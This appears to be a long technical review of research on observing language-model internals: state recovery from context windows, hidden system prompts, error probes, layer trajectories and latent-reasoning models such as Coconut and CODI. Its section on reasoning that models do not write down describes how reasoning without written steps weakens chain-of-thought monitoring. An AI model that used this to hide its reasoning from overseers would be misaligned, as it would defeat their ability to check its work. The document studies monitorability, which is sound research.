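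Suppose the window holds four words and the prompt is "is it cold today". If the model writes "no it feels warm", the window becomes "it cold today no", then "cold today no it", then "today no it feels", and finally "no it feels warm", at which point the state is exactly the model's output.

The proof does not use any property of φ, so the theorem would also hold for a program that picked words at random. The theorem follows from the design of the window, so we can't use it to infer what the network has learned.

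The theorem also concerns the present state, so the starting state may remain unknown. Two prompts that lead to the same C tokens leave the same window, and from then on the model's behavior doesn't depend on which prompt it was given. In practice the window is often much longer than the answer. If a model with a 100,000-token window writes 500 tokens, the whole prompt is still in the window, so a reader needs both the prompt and the answer to recover the state, and with both can recover it from the beginning.

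### Feedback outside the vocabulary

The argument depends on the model feeding back exactly the text the reader sees. Some models that reason in hidden states instead feed back a vector of numbers that matches no word, while the reader sees only words.

A model's state cannot always be recovered from its text. For example, a model could have a single number as its state, halve it at each step, and print "yes" whenever it is above zero. This model prints "yes" forever whether it starts from 0.8 or 0.6, so no amount of text distinguishes the two states. The second theorem of Liu and colleagues relies on a similar construction, in which the state changes within a region where the visible output stays the same. This works only if the reader sees less than the model feeds back, since anyone who saw the full vectors could rebuild the window exactly as before.

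The theorem shows only that such models exist. The first section's example of a number that doubles at each step has an output as coarse as "yes" or "no", yet any two states eventually produce different outputs. Feeding back vectors therefore removes the guarantee that the text determines the state, but whether the state is still observable depends on the particular network.

### Hidden prompts in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2

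Part of an ordinary language model's state can also be hidden from the user. Many providers put a set of instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. Liu and colleagues modelled this prompt as an extra slot in the window that the user cannot read and that never drops out.

They tested how much of this hidden part a reader could recover on two models that are now old and small, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. The user prompts were sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They ran the model on each sentence with 100 different single-token hidden prompts, generating up to 100 tokens each time. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so any difference in the text had to come from the hidden token. They then looked for the largest group of hidden prompts that produced identical text.

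Two further tests changed what was hidden. One replaced the token with a vector that was the average of ten random tokens. In the other, the hidden slot worked as a memory that received a weighted blend of the model's m most probable next tokens after each step. The reader did not know m, which ranged from 1 to 20.

| What the reader does not know | Largest group with identical text, GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
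|---|---|---|
| A hidden token | about 35% | about 20% |
| A hidden vector | about 70% | about 15% |
| The number of tokens blended into memory | about 80% | about 30% |

The internal trajectories within these groups nearly always differed, even though their text was identical. There were enough possible texts to tell the hidden tokens apart, since GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and the first token of the text alone could in principle identify one hidden token out of 100.

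Greedy decoding explains part of the result. Suppose the model gives "good" a probability of 0.6 and "bad" 0.4 with one hidden token, and 0.7 and 0.3 with another. Greedy decoding picks the most probable word, so the model writes "good" both times. A reader who saw the probabilities could tell the cases apart, and a reader who sampled the first word a few hundred times usually could too. The experiments did not cover random sampling.

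The figures also apply to a reader who does not choose the user prompt to reveal the hidden token. Albertini and Sontag's definition of observability allows the observer to choose any input, and a sentence from a film review may be a poor choice. Liu and colleagues used gradient descent to search for a single input vector that made GPT-2's next-token probabilities differ as much as possible between hidden tokens. With this input and 1,000 possible hidden tokens, the largest group with identical text shrank to about 1 percent. Someone able to feed the model arbitrary vectors could therefore recover most of the hidden information, but an ordinary user cannot do this. Some hidden tokens still gave identical text, though a better input might have separated those as well.

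A single hidden token is also the mildest case. Real system prompts are many sentences long and are written to change what the model does, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often two real system prompts would produce the same text.

### From tokens to activations

Anyone who has the model's weights and all the text in its context window can run the network again and recompute every activation at every layer. The state, in the control-theoretic sense, is then fully known. This gives the same numbers that a researcher could record while the model runs, but it does not show what any activation means.

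The window is also far from a minimal state. In the divisibility task from the first section, the histories 1 and 100 are equivalent but are different windows. Recovering the window shows which of the two the model has read, but not whether the model treats them alike, which an analyst would need to know before saying that it represents the remainder.

Liu and colleagues group windows in this way and call a set of inputs that produce the same output vector a "meaning". They show that, under the conditions of the first theorem, a reader can also recover the meaning of the current window. "Meaning" here is a label for an equivalence class, so a reader can know that two sentences belong to the same class without knowing what the class is about.

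### Steering the state with prompts

The same group had earlier studied controllability in *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023). Controllability of the token window is as easy to establish as recovery of the state, since a user who may type C tokens can set the window to anything. They asked the harder question of whether a prompt can bring the model to any chosen meaning when the model writes the text.

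The paper shows that a well-trained model can reach any meaning with a small but nonzero probability. Random sampling gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite sentence is possible. But if each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.01, the sentence has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and will practically never appear. The paper therefore introduces a stronger requirement, that the model reach the target almost certainly, and derives conditions under which a model meets it within the space of meanings. The same analysis suggests that a designer could change the sampling step to keep the model away from unwanted regions.

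Soatto and colleagues call their work a provisional first attempt, and they exclude models that write down intermediate reasoning. Their conclusions apply to real models only to the extent that those models fit their definition of a well-trained model.

### Errors that confidence does not show

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) uses "observability" for a kind of decodability, namely whether a model's middle layers contain signs of an error that its output does not show.

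A token's loss is high when the model gave that token a low probability. The model's confidence, the probability of its top choice, already predicts much of this loss. Carmichael therefore trains a linear probe to detect tokens whose loss is higher than the confidence and the overall size of the activations would predict. The score is the rank correlation between the probe's output and the loss, controlling for confidence and activation size.

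In the smallest GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after this correction. Across 14 models, the correction removed 60.3 percent of the correlation on average. Anyone who reports that a probe can detect a model's errors should therefore check how much of the result comes from confidence, which is available without a probe. In GPT-2, a correlation of 0.140 remained even when the correction also included the predictions of a small network trained on the last layer.

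The corrected score varied widely between models:

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 0.286 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 0.091 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | not given | not given | 0.263 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.093 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0.313 |

The Pythia models offer the best comparison because their developers trained them on the same data in nearly the same way. Three of them, with 24 layers and 16 heads each, scored between 0.100 and 0.106, while six with other shapes scored between 0.21 and 0.38. The low scores came about during training. The 1.4B model's score fell from 0.314 early in training to 0.106 by the end, although its perplexity kept improving and ended lower than the 1B model's (18.4 against 20.6). A linear probe can thus get worse at finding a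 model's errors while the model gets better at predicting text.

This evidence does not fully support the paper's title. Only two Pythia sizes, one of them trained twice, have the low-scoring shape of 24 layers and 16 heads. No other size has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so it is impossible to tell whether the number of layers or the number of heads matters. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, number of heads and width, yet one scores more than three times as high as the other. In that case, the training recipe must matter at least as much as the shape.

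The practical benefit is also smaller than it first appears. Carmichael reports that on question-answering tasks, a probe that flags 20 percent of cases catches about one in eight of the errors that confidence misses. But flagging cases at random would also catch some of those errors, and Carmichael calculated no random baseline for these tasks, so the figure is not evidence that the probe is useful there. On ordinary text, where an "error" is any token with above-median loss, the GPT-2 probe alone caught 14.9 percent of errors at the same flag rate, compared with 13.0 percent expected from a random ranking. The probes for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, where the signal is nearly absent, still caught 11.6 and 12.0 percent. On fluent falsehoods, the probe did little better than chance.

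Carmichael states that the score measures what a linear readout can extract, not what the model's computation uses. The study includes no interventions that could show what the computation uses.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

Many developers rely on text to oversee their models. They often have a second model read the first model's actions and chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works best when the first model cannot solve a hard problem without writing out its steps.

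The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties this kind of oversight relies on are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

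One of these properties is the need to write out working. AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write any. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are for people, and the model answers far more quickly.

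*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar figure with a broader set of tasks, including puzzles and problems that require many sequential steps. It estimates how long humans take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time without written reasoning. The estimate is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could plausibly be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because the model solved nearly every task in the set. The researchers had earlier forecast, from models released up to April 2026, that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

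The trend is likely to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that models whose initial training made them better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without written steps. Some changes to the architecture also improve this kind of reasoning.

All of this is consistent with the first theorem. But when a model answers without writing out intermediate steps, its context window contains only the problem and the answer, so two models that reached the same answer by different methods would leave identical text.

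## Layer-by-layer trajectories in language models

When depth plays the role of time, each layer of a transformer moves the state by one step:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

Here h(l) is the residual stream at layer l, and f_l is the update that the layer's attention and feed-forward blocks add to it. Euler's method for solving differential equations takes steps of the same form. This resemblance is one reason researchers have looked for velocities, curves and attractors inside a forward pass, a single run of the model over a text.

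### A different map at every layer

The weak point of this view is that each layer has its own weights, so the map f differs from layer to layer. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls this map non-autonomous. If one layer leaves a state unchanged, the next layer will usually change it.

Suppose a model's state is a single number, and each of its three layers moves the state halfway toward a target. The targets are 2, 6 and −5. Taken alone, each layer has an attracting fixed point at its target. But a state that starts at 0 moves to 1, 3.5 and −0.75, and a state that starts at 8 moves to 5, 5.5 and 0.25. Neither state settles, although the gap between them shrinks from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. Trajectories can thus approach one another without an attractor. An analyst who sees this in a transformer has found contraction, which is a weaker property than having an attractor.

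Decision regions do carry over to the layers of a language model. At any layer, some set of states leads to the same output after the remaining layers run. This set differs from layer to layer, and finding it requires the rest of the network as well as the recorded states.

### Velocity, dimension and recovery

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They took a reading before each attention block and each feed-forward block, which gave 64 points along the depth of the model. Velocity, the distance between consecutive points, was roughly constant in the early layers and rose most steeply in the last third.

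Successive states nevertheless pointed in increasingly similar directions, which is possible because the states also grew longer. A sideways step of length 3 turns a state of length 10 by about 17 degrees, while a sideways step of length 10 turns a state of length 100 by only about 6 degrees. Each block rescales the state before using it, so the change in direction probably matters more to later layers than the velocity does.

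The later layers also needed fewer principal components (the directions that capture the most variance) to account for the same share of the variance. The researchers then plotted each unit's activation against its rate of change over depth. The average unit made 10.74 loops in this plot, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. They liken the loops to unstable periodic orbits. However, a system can have a periodic orbit only if the same rule applies each time the state returns to an earlier value. Any activation that repeatedly rises and falls will also loop in such a plot.

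To test for attractors, they moved the state to points on a grid in the plane of the first two principal components, then let the remaining layers run. After a move at layer 7, 15 or 23, the trajectory returned close to its normal path. After a move at layer 0, it often ended far from that path, and a move at layer 31 had an even larger effect. The layer 31 result is little evidence for or against attraction, because a 32-layer model has almost no layers left at that point for the trajectory to return.

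The recoveries are more interesting, but they come from one prompt ("I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.") and the plot shows only two of 4,096 dimensions. The experiment compared trajectories, not the model's predictions, so it cannot show whether the moved states stayed in the same decision region. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such large jumps may not reveal how the model responds to subtler changes.

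Jaca and colleagues made much smaller changes, at the input of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The difference between the original and altered states grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about level through the middle layers and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, the difference was proportional to the size of the initial change. Strong attraction there would have made it shrink. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of change, so both results may hold, but together they do not establish an attractor.

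Some researchers infer attractors without disturbing the state. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) gave 150 short prompts to three small models. In the middle and late layers, representations of prompts about the same category, such as animals, lay closer to each other than to those of other prompts, which they describe as convergence into "attractor basins". But related prompts can end up close together because the model computes similar things for them, whether or not a displaced state would return. They call all their findings observational, and one figure caption refers to "mock data", so the paper's numbers need replication.

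### Measures of motion and wrong answers

If reasoning is a path through state space, the paths of sound and faulty reasoning might differ in shape. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice benchmarks by running a model on each question followed by one candidate answer, then checking whether simple measures of the path could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

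The table shows their measures for a path through the states (0, 0), (3, 4), (3, 10) and (3, 18). Its steps are (3, 4), (0, 6) and (0, 8).

| Measure | Definition | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | length of each step | 5, 6, 8 |
| Acceleration | change in velocity | 1, 2 |
| Jerk | change in acceleration | 1 |
| Directional curvature | cosine of the angle between successive steps | 0.8, 1 |
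| Kinematic curvature | length of the change between steps, divided by velocity squared | 0.10, 0.03 |
| Arc length | sum of all velocities | 19 |

The names of these measures can mislead, since directional curvature is highest when the path does not bend, and kinematic curvature is above zero at the last step only because the path speeds up.

None of these measures worked consistently. In Llama 3.1 8B, velocity was the best measure, but it beat the model's own choice of answer on only some benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-14B, most of the measures did better than chance, but none came close to the model's own accuracy except on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Every measure in the table reduces a step to its length or its angle to the previous step, so none records the step's direction in the space.

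Damirchi and colleagues therefore trained an LSTM on the displacements themselves, the vectors h(l+1) − h(l), for every token and layer. Trained on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, it averaged 79.3 percent accuracy on eight other benchmarks, compared with 70.5 percent for a linear probe on the middle layer. The LSTM also outperformed the probe on average on unseen benchmarks after training on each of seven other datasets, although for one of them the advantage was less than a percentage point.

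The order of the displacements carried some of the signal, since a classifier that ignored it averaged only 73.2 percent on the unseen benchmarks. The benefit of using displacements instead of states is less clear. When trained on states, the same LSTM transferred better than the displacement version from ARC-Challenge (83.6 percent) and slightly better from ARC-Easy, but much worse from OpenBookQA (69.9 against 76.8 percent). Much of the LSTM's advantage over the probe may therefore come from using every token and layer instead of one layer.

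One score also suggests that the classifier may detect something other than sound reasoning. When trained on ARC-Challenge, it scored 96.9 percent on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, higher than the 85.1 percent scored by a classifier trained on BoolQ itself.

### What a displacement leaves out

A displacement records how far and in which direction the state moved, but not where it started. Steps from (5, 0) to (5, 1) and from (2, 0) to (2, 1) both have the displacement (0, 1). If the first coordinate encoded whether a passage supports the candidate answer, the displacement would not show it.

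A complete list of displacements loses less information than this. Only the starting state is missing, because the displacements from the first layer onward add up to the difference between the current state and the starting state. An LSTM given the displacements that led to (5, 0) and those that led to (2, 0) could in principle distinguish the two states, but it would have to learn to keep that sum over a long sequence.

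*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (August 2026) measured the loss in Llama 3.1 8B, counting an answer as correct only if the right candidate outscored every wrong one. On ARC-Challenge, a linear probe on the state at layer 14 was correct on 68.6 percent of questions, and an LSTM on displacements was correct on 62.2 percent. Damirchi and colleagues had reported 82.2 percent for training and testing on the same benchmark, so such figures depend heavily on the details of training and scoring.

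The state also has a disadvantage: it contains more information about the answer's wording, which a classifier can use as a shortcut. The researchers used regression to predict a numerical summary of the answer's text. The regression explained 8.6 percent of the variation when it used the probe's state, but only 0.7 percent when it used the displacement LSTM's output. The comparison is uneven because the state is 4,096 raw numbers, while the LSTM's output is a trained summary of 256. The probe also finally reduces its state to a single score.

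In addition to the displacements, the proposed detector uses two limited descriptions of the state. Both use states from six layers between the 8th and the 28th, with each state first scaled to length 1.

- The region reader takes the state at the answer's last token, compresses it and replaces it with the nearest of 128 learned vectors. The detector then knows only which of 128 regions the state was in.
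- The direction reader keeps a compressed version of the scaled states at all the answer's tokens, so it retains finer differences.

In the example above, scaling turns both (5, 0) and (2, 0) into (1, 0), so the starting points still look the same. The end points become (0.98, 0.20) and (0.89, 0.45), which the direction reader can tell apart.

The researchers trained each detector on one benchmark and tested it on others. The table shows each detector's average accuracy, in percent, on the reasoning benchmarks it was not trained on.

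| Training benchmark | Linear probe | Displacements only | Displacements, region and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 64.0 | 67.0 | 73.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 56.0 | 60.8 | 70.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.1 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| Social IQa | 55.3 | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| HellaSwag | 45.6 | 58.2 | 66.7 |

An LSTM on displacements with five times as many parameters as the full detector still scored about ten points lower, so the detector's size does not explain the gain. The depth of the added states mattered more. In a separate comparison, a detector trained on ARC-Challenge averaged 75.6 percent across the reasoning benchmarks when the two readers used the middle third of the network, 69.5 percent with the last third and 63.7 percent with the first.

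The detectors also transferred to factual errors, which they had not been trained on. On three test sets in which each wrong option changes one fact in a correct passage, the full detector scored 52 to 70 percent and beat both simpler detectors, but the model's own probabilities scored higher, at 58 to 75 percent. On a fourth set, where the task is to judge whether evidence supports a claim, the full detector scored 67.1 percent and the model's probabilities scored 65.1 percent.

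These results are good evidence that the residual stream contains information about correctness that transfers between benchmarks. They do not show that the model has "correct" and "incorrect" regions and uses them to produce its answers, because the detector learned the 128 regions from labelled answers and the study did not alter any states inside the model.

The reasoning results are evidence against reading the detector's regions as the model's own decision regions. When the researchers ranked the candidate answers by the probability the model gave to their words, the model was right on 55.1 percent of questions on average, and the detector on 73.1 percent. So on many questions the detector picked the right answer while the model ranked a wrong one higher. The detector's boundary must therefore differ from the model's own, at least when the question takes this form. The model might still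 use the same information under another prompt, such as one that lists all the options.

### One linear map for all layers

Bernard Koopman showed in 1931 that a nonlinear system can be described by a linear operator on functions of its state, although the operator usually needs infinitely many dimensions. In practice, researchers approximate it with a finite matrix, as Naiman and Azencot did to model how a sentiment network's state changes from token to token. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, modeled the change from layer to layer instead. For each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large set of exam questions, they fitted a single matrix A so that Ah(l) was as close as possible to h(l+1) across all layers and 100 prompts.

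In Qwen2.5-3B, the matrix's average error was about 18 percent of the length of the next state. Much of this accuracy comes from each layer changing the state only slightly. On the five subjects where both were tested, the matrix had an error of 19.0 percent, compared with 24.5 percent for predicting no change.

They also report that the matrix explains about 99 percent of the variance at each step between layers 3 and 33. The figure is slightly below zero at the first step and 73 percent at the last. This measure is generous because they calculate it as one minus the squared error, so an error of 24.5 percent counts as 94 percent explained. Each prediction also starts from the true previous state, as in Naiman and Azencot's test.

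The eigenvalues and any fixed points of a single fitted matrix are properties of the fit, so they don't restore the concepts that changing weights had ruled out. In the three-layer example, averaging the layers gives the map x/2 + 0.5, which has a fixed point at 1, but none of the three layers leaves 1 unchanged.

Kayal and Dashti use the 50 strongest modes of each matrix, its main directions in state space, as a "fingerprint" of the subject. For 72 percent of subjects, the most similar fingerprint came from the same broad category, such as the humanities, compared with 24 percent by chance. When they split a subject's prompts into two halves, the two fingerprints matched 97 percent of the time. Machine learning was among the nearest neighbours of econometrics and computer security, and Kayal and Dashti suggest the model may apply a shared quantitative computation to all three.

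A simpler explanation is that prompts on related subjects share vocabulary and so produce similar states. The fingerprints could then reflect where the states are rather than how the layers change them. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the fingerprints with a static description, such as the average state for each subject, or intervene on the directions they found. An observer can use the fingerprints to tell subjects apart, but there is no evidence yet that the model relies on those directions.

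### Removing attention or feed-forward updates

In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) define a "basin" as a set of states that lead to the same output through the remaining layers. A state here is the residual stream at all positions in the text. A basin in this sense is a decision region, and they state that it is not a basin of attraction in the usual sense.

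The researchers studied Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. Its attention and feed-forward blocks read the same state and their updates add up, so either update can be deleted. The researchers deleted all attention updates or all feed-forward updates from some layer k onward, then checked where the altered model ranked the intact model's top word. The table gives that rank for one of their two prompts, "It would be a good idea to use this technique when".

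| First layer affected | Rank without attention | Rank without feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 |

Removing attention from layer 20 onward did not change the model's top-ranked word, so by then the state was in a region where that word no longer depended on attention. The researchers suggest that attention first selects a region and the feed-forward blocks then refine the state within it.

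The feed-forward column does not fit this account neatly. Deleting feed-forward updates from layer 16 onward left the top word in place, but deleting fewer of them, from layer 20 onward, changed it. When the deletions began at layer 12, the original word also kept a better rank without feed-forward updates than without attention. However, the entropy of the distribution over words changed more without feed-forward updates (5.03) than without attention (0.56). Whether the model is still in "the same region" therefore depends on whether it is judged by word rank or by entropy.

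The depth at which a prediction settles also depends on how much change an analyst tolerates. The researchers say that different tokens settle at different depths, but they set no numerical threshold. Their published values show the effect of the threshold at two positions in the second prompt, where they removed attention updates everywhere except at the final position. If the prediction's entropy can change by up to 1.0, the prediction at "recognition" settles at layer 10 and the one at "symbolic" at layer 17. With a limit of 0.5, both settle at layer 18.

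An intervention that starts at a later layer deletes fewer updates, so its effect would tend to be smaller even if every layer mattered equally. Deleting the same number of layers at different depths would show whether attention matters less in later layers.

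## Models that reason in hidden states

An ordinary language model that reasons step by step turns its final hidden vector into a word and takes that word as its next input. A latent reasoning model feeds the hidden vector back directly and produces no text until it answers, so overseers have no written intermediate steps to check.

### Coconut and CODI

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut ("chain of continuous thought") in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. A "continuous thought" is a vector that the model feeds back to itself. Training begins with examples whose reasoning steps are all in words. At each later stage, the researchers replace one more written step with one or two thoughts, until only the question, the thoughts and the answer remain. The training loss covers only the text after the thoughts, so the thoughts have to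 help predict that text but don't have to encode the steps they replaced.

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains one model on two tasks in a single stage. In the first task, the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, and in the second it produces six hidden-state thoughts instead. The training pulls the activations just before the answer in the second task toward those in the first. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, a CODI model built on GPT-2 scored 43.7 percent, compared with 44.1 percent for GPT-2 with written reasoning and 19.1 percent with none.

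In both designs, the time steps are positions in the sequence. Each later step can attend to the question and to all earlier thoughts, so the state includes all of these and not just the latest thought. A model could therefore compute the answer from the question without using its thoughts.

### The first readings

Hao and colleagues studied Coconut on ProsQA, a set of puzzles with facts of the form "every yumpus is a rempus". The facts form a graph, and the model has to find a path through it. They stopped the model after one or two thoughts, made it continue in words, and measured the probability of each concept it might name next. In one puzzle about "Alex", the most probable of four concepts after one thought was "lempus", at 0.33. After two thoughts, the most probable concept was "rorpus", at 0.87, and the path to "rorpus" goes through "grimpus" rather than "lempus".

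Hao and colleagues concluded that a thought can encode several alternative next steps, which later papers call superposition, and that this lets the model perform a breadth-first search, exploring all the options at one depth before going deeper. But any model spreads its probability over several candidates when the next word is uncertain, whether or not it is searching.

The original Coconut results already gave a reason for caution. They included a version trained with the same curriculum, in which fixed "pause" tokens replaced the thoughts, so no vector was fed back. This version scored 96.6 percent on ProsQA, close to Coconut's 97.0 percent, but 24.1 percent on GSM8k, well below Coconut's 34.1 percent.

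Shen and colleagues converted each of CODI's thoughts into its five most probable words. In one problem, the thoughts gave the intermediate results 20, 7 and 27, separated by apparently meaningless tokens. Among problems CODI solved, the decoded results matched the reference solution in 97.1 percent of those with one intermediate step, 83.9 percent with two and 75.0 percent with three. Shen and colleagues call these "observable intermediate results", and later researchers describe the thoughts as a scratchpad that stores numbers for subsequent steps. Shen and colleagues did not test whether changing a stored number would change the answer.

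### Patterns in the control models

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested both readings against models that lack the proposed cause. They trained versions of GPT-2 separately on ProsQA and GSM8k and compared Coconut and CODI with four controls:

- a pause model, with Coconut's curriculum but no recurrence;
- a Coconut model with an altered curriculum, which mixed in examples from other stages with probability 0.3;
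- GPT-2 without this training;
- GPT-2 trained to write out its reasoning.

For the graph puzzles, they repeated Hao and colleagues' measurement over the whole test set. As expected from a breadth-first search, Coconut put more probability on concepts that led to the target as the number of thoughts grew, and its uncertainty fell. The pause model showed the same pattern without recurrence. The Coconut model with the altered curriculum kept the recurrence but showed the reverse, so the pattern depends on the curriculum. Nearly all the probability on candidate concepts went to those that led to the target, whereas superposition requires wrong candidates to keep some probability too.

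For arithmetic, the researchers converted the thoughts into words and checked them against the reference steps. The pause model's thoughts matched an intermediate result more often overall than CODI's did. Both versions of Coconut, and even the model trained on written reasoning, alternated between results and other tokens somewhat as CODI did. In every model, the match between each thought and the reference step in the same position became much worse at later steps, which an ordered scratchpad would not produce.

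These controls show that neither pattern is specific to the mechanism researchers used to explain it. They don't rule out that the models are searching or storing numbers. The pause model has as many extra positions as Coconut and might carry out a search across its layers.

### Removing and restoring thoughts

Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts at test time. The table gives each GPT-2 model's accuracy in percent.

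| Model | Graph puzzles | Without thoughts | Arithmetic | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, altered curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause model | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut does not need its thoughts to solve the graph puzzles, so its accuracy there cannot depend on a search carried out in them. On arithmetic, it loses most of its accuracy without them. Part of that loss probably comes from the unfamiliar format, since the GPT-2 model that Hao and colleagues trained without any reasoning scored 16.5 percent, twice Coconut's score without its thoughts. The model with the altered curriculum improves without its thoughts. It may fall back on writing out its steps, an ability that its mixed training examples would have preserved.

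A model that can do without its thoughts might still use them when they are present. To test this, the researchers used causal tracing, which involves three runs. The clean run uses the original question and the corrupted run uses a question with a different answer. The third run repeats the corrupted one, but with activations from the clean run copied in at chosen positions. The score is

recovery = 1 − D(patched) / D(corrupted)

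where D is the divergence of a run's word probabilities from those of the clean run. If the corrupted run's divergence is 4 and copying reduces it to 1, the recovery is 0.75.

On the graph puzzles, copying the activations at the question's positions restored the clean output, while copying the thoughts had almost no effect. On arithmetic, copying all the thoughts together gave the best recovery in CODI and both versions of Coconut, even though the context still contained the wrong question. This is the best evidence in the study that thoughts carry information the model uses, but it does not show what that information is, because copying replaces everything in the thoughts at once.

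### A few sensitive directions

The researchers next asked which directions within a thought matter. For each step, they computed how the loss changes with each component of the thought, collected these gradients over many examples, and kept the main directions that covered 95 percent of their total strength. In Coconut this took about 12 of 768 dimensions on the graph puzzles and 127 on arithmetic. They then multiplied the part of the thought that lies in these directions by a factor α:

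h′ = h + (α − 1)BBᵀh

The columns of B are the chosen directions. Setting α to 0 removes the part of the thought that lies along these directions, and setting α above 1 amplifies it. For example, if the thought is (0.1, 4) and only the first axis is sensitive, α = 0 gives (0, 4) and α = 10 gives (1, 4). The control applies the same scaling along an equal number of random directions.

Removing the sensitive directions lowered every model's accuracy on arithmetic, while removing random directions had no effect. Amplifying either kind changed answers about equally often, so only the removal test distinguishes the sensitive directions from random ones.

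The graph puzzles gave the opposite result. Removing the sensitive directions did not reduce accuracy, but strongly amplifying them changed the answers of Coconut and the pause model far more often than amplifying random ones did. In Coconut, the random pushes were larger, so size does not explain the difference. The sensitive directions hold only 2.6 percent of a thought's length, whereas 12 random directions would hold about an eighth on average. Still, multiplying by 100 makes the sensitive part more than twice as long as the original thought, and such states never occur in normal use.

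Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of thoughts ranges from weak to strong, and that analysts should treat thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". The arithmetic results support this well. On the graph puzzles, the amplification test shows that later computation can respond to the thoughts, which is close to passing Kalman's test of observability but is weaker evidence of causal use. The researchers never replaced one intermediate number with another and checked for the corresponding wrong answer.

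The shape of the trajectories partly matched these differences. On the graph puzzles, copying the previous thought predicted the next one about as well as any fitted rule, except in the model with the altered curriculum. On arithmetic, the thoughts of CODI and both Coconut models changed in more structured ways. But in a replication with Llama 3.2 1B, the stability of the sensitive directions no longer tracked the thoughts' influence.

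At the larger size, the pause model again reproduced Coconut's pattern on the graph puzzles, but CODI's regular alternation between numbers and other tokens disappeared. Copying in clean thoughts still worked well in CODI. In Coconut, copying in all of them restored almost nothing, even though removing the thoughts cut arithmetic accuracy from 33.2 to 12.1 percent. A large drop after removal is therefore not enough to show that the thoughts held the missing information.

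### Other causal tests

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, reached a more negative conclusion with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They swapped the reasoning between different MMLU exam questions. In Llama 3 8B, swapping written reasoning lowered accuracy from 62.8 to 43.4 percent, while swapping Coconut thoughts changed it only from 60.9 to 61.0 percent. Across four models, swapping written reasoning changed 53 to 75 percent of answers, and swapping thoughts changed 8 to 23 percent.

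Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are placeholders and that the model reasons elsewhere. This agrees with the graph-puzzle results but not with the arithmetic ones. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. They trained their models on logic puzzles and tested the exchange on exam questions, so training did little to make the thoughts carry information specific to those questions.

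*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a finer intervention that overwrites one thought in Coconut or CODI and lets the model recompute all the later ones. According to Aswal and colleagues, the effects varied across steps and extended beyond neighbouring ones. They also cite experiments by Chang and colleagues in which early thoughts could steer the result. The choice of step can therefore affect whether an intervention has a detectable effect.

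The breadth-first reading also has theoretical support. Hao and colleagues, who kept this reading in a revision dated August 2026, cite a proof-based analysis by Zhu and colleagues in which continuous thoughts encode several paths at once and solve certain tasks more efficiently than words can. But the analysis only shows what a model could do with its thoughts, so it can't refute an experiment in which a trained model does equally well without them.

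### One block applied many times

A second kind of latent reasoning takes place in depth, before the model produces each word. A recurrent-depth or looped transformer passes its state through the same layers repeatedly. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) introduced one with 3.5 billion parameters, now known as Huginn, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Two initial layers turn the text into an embedding e. A block R of four layers then updates a state s, which starts from random numbers:

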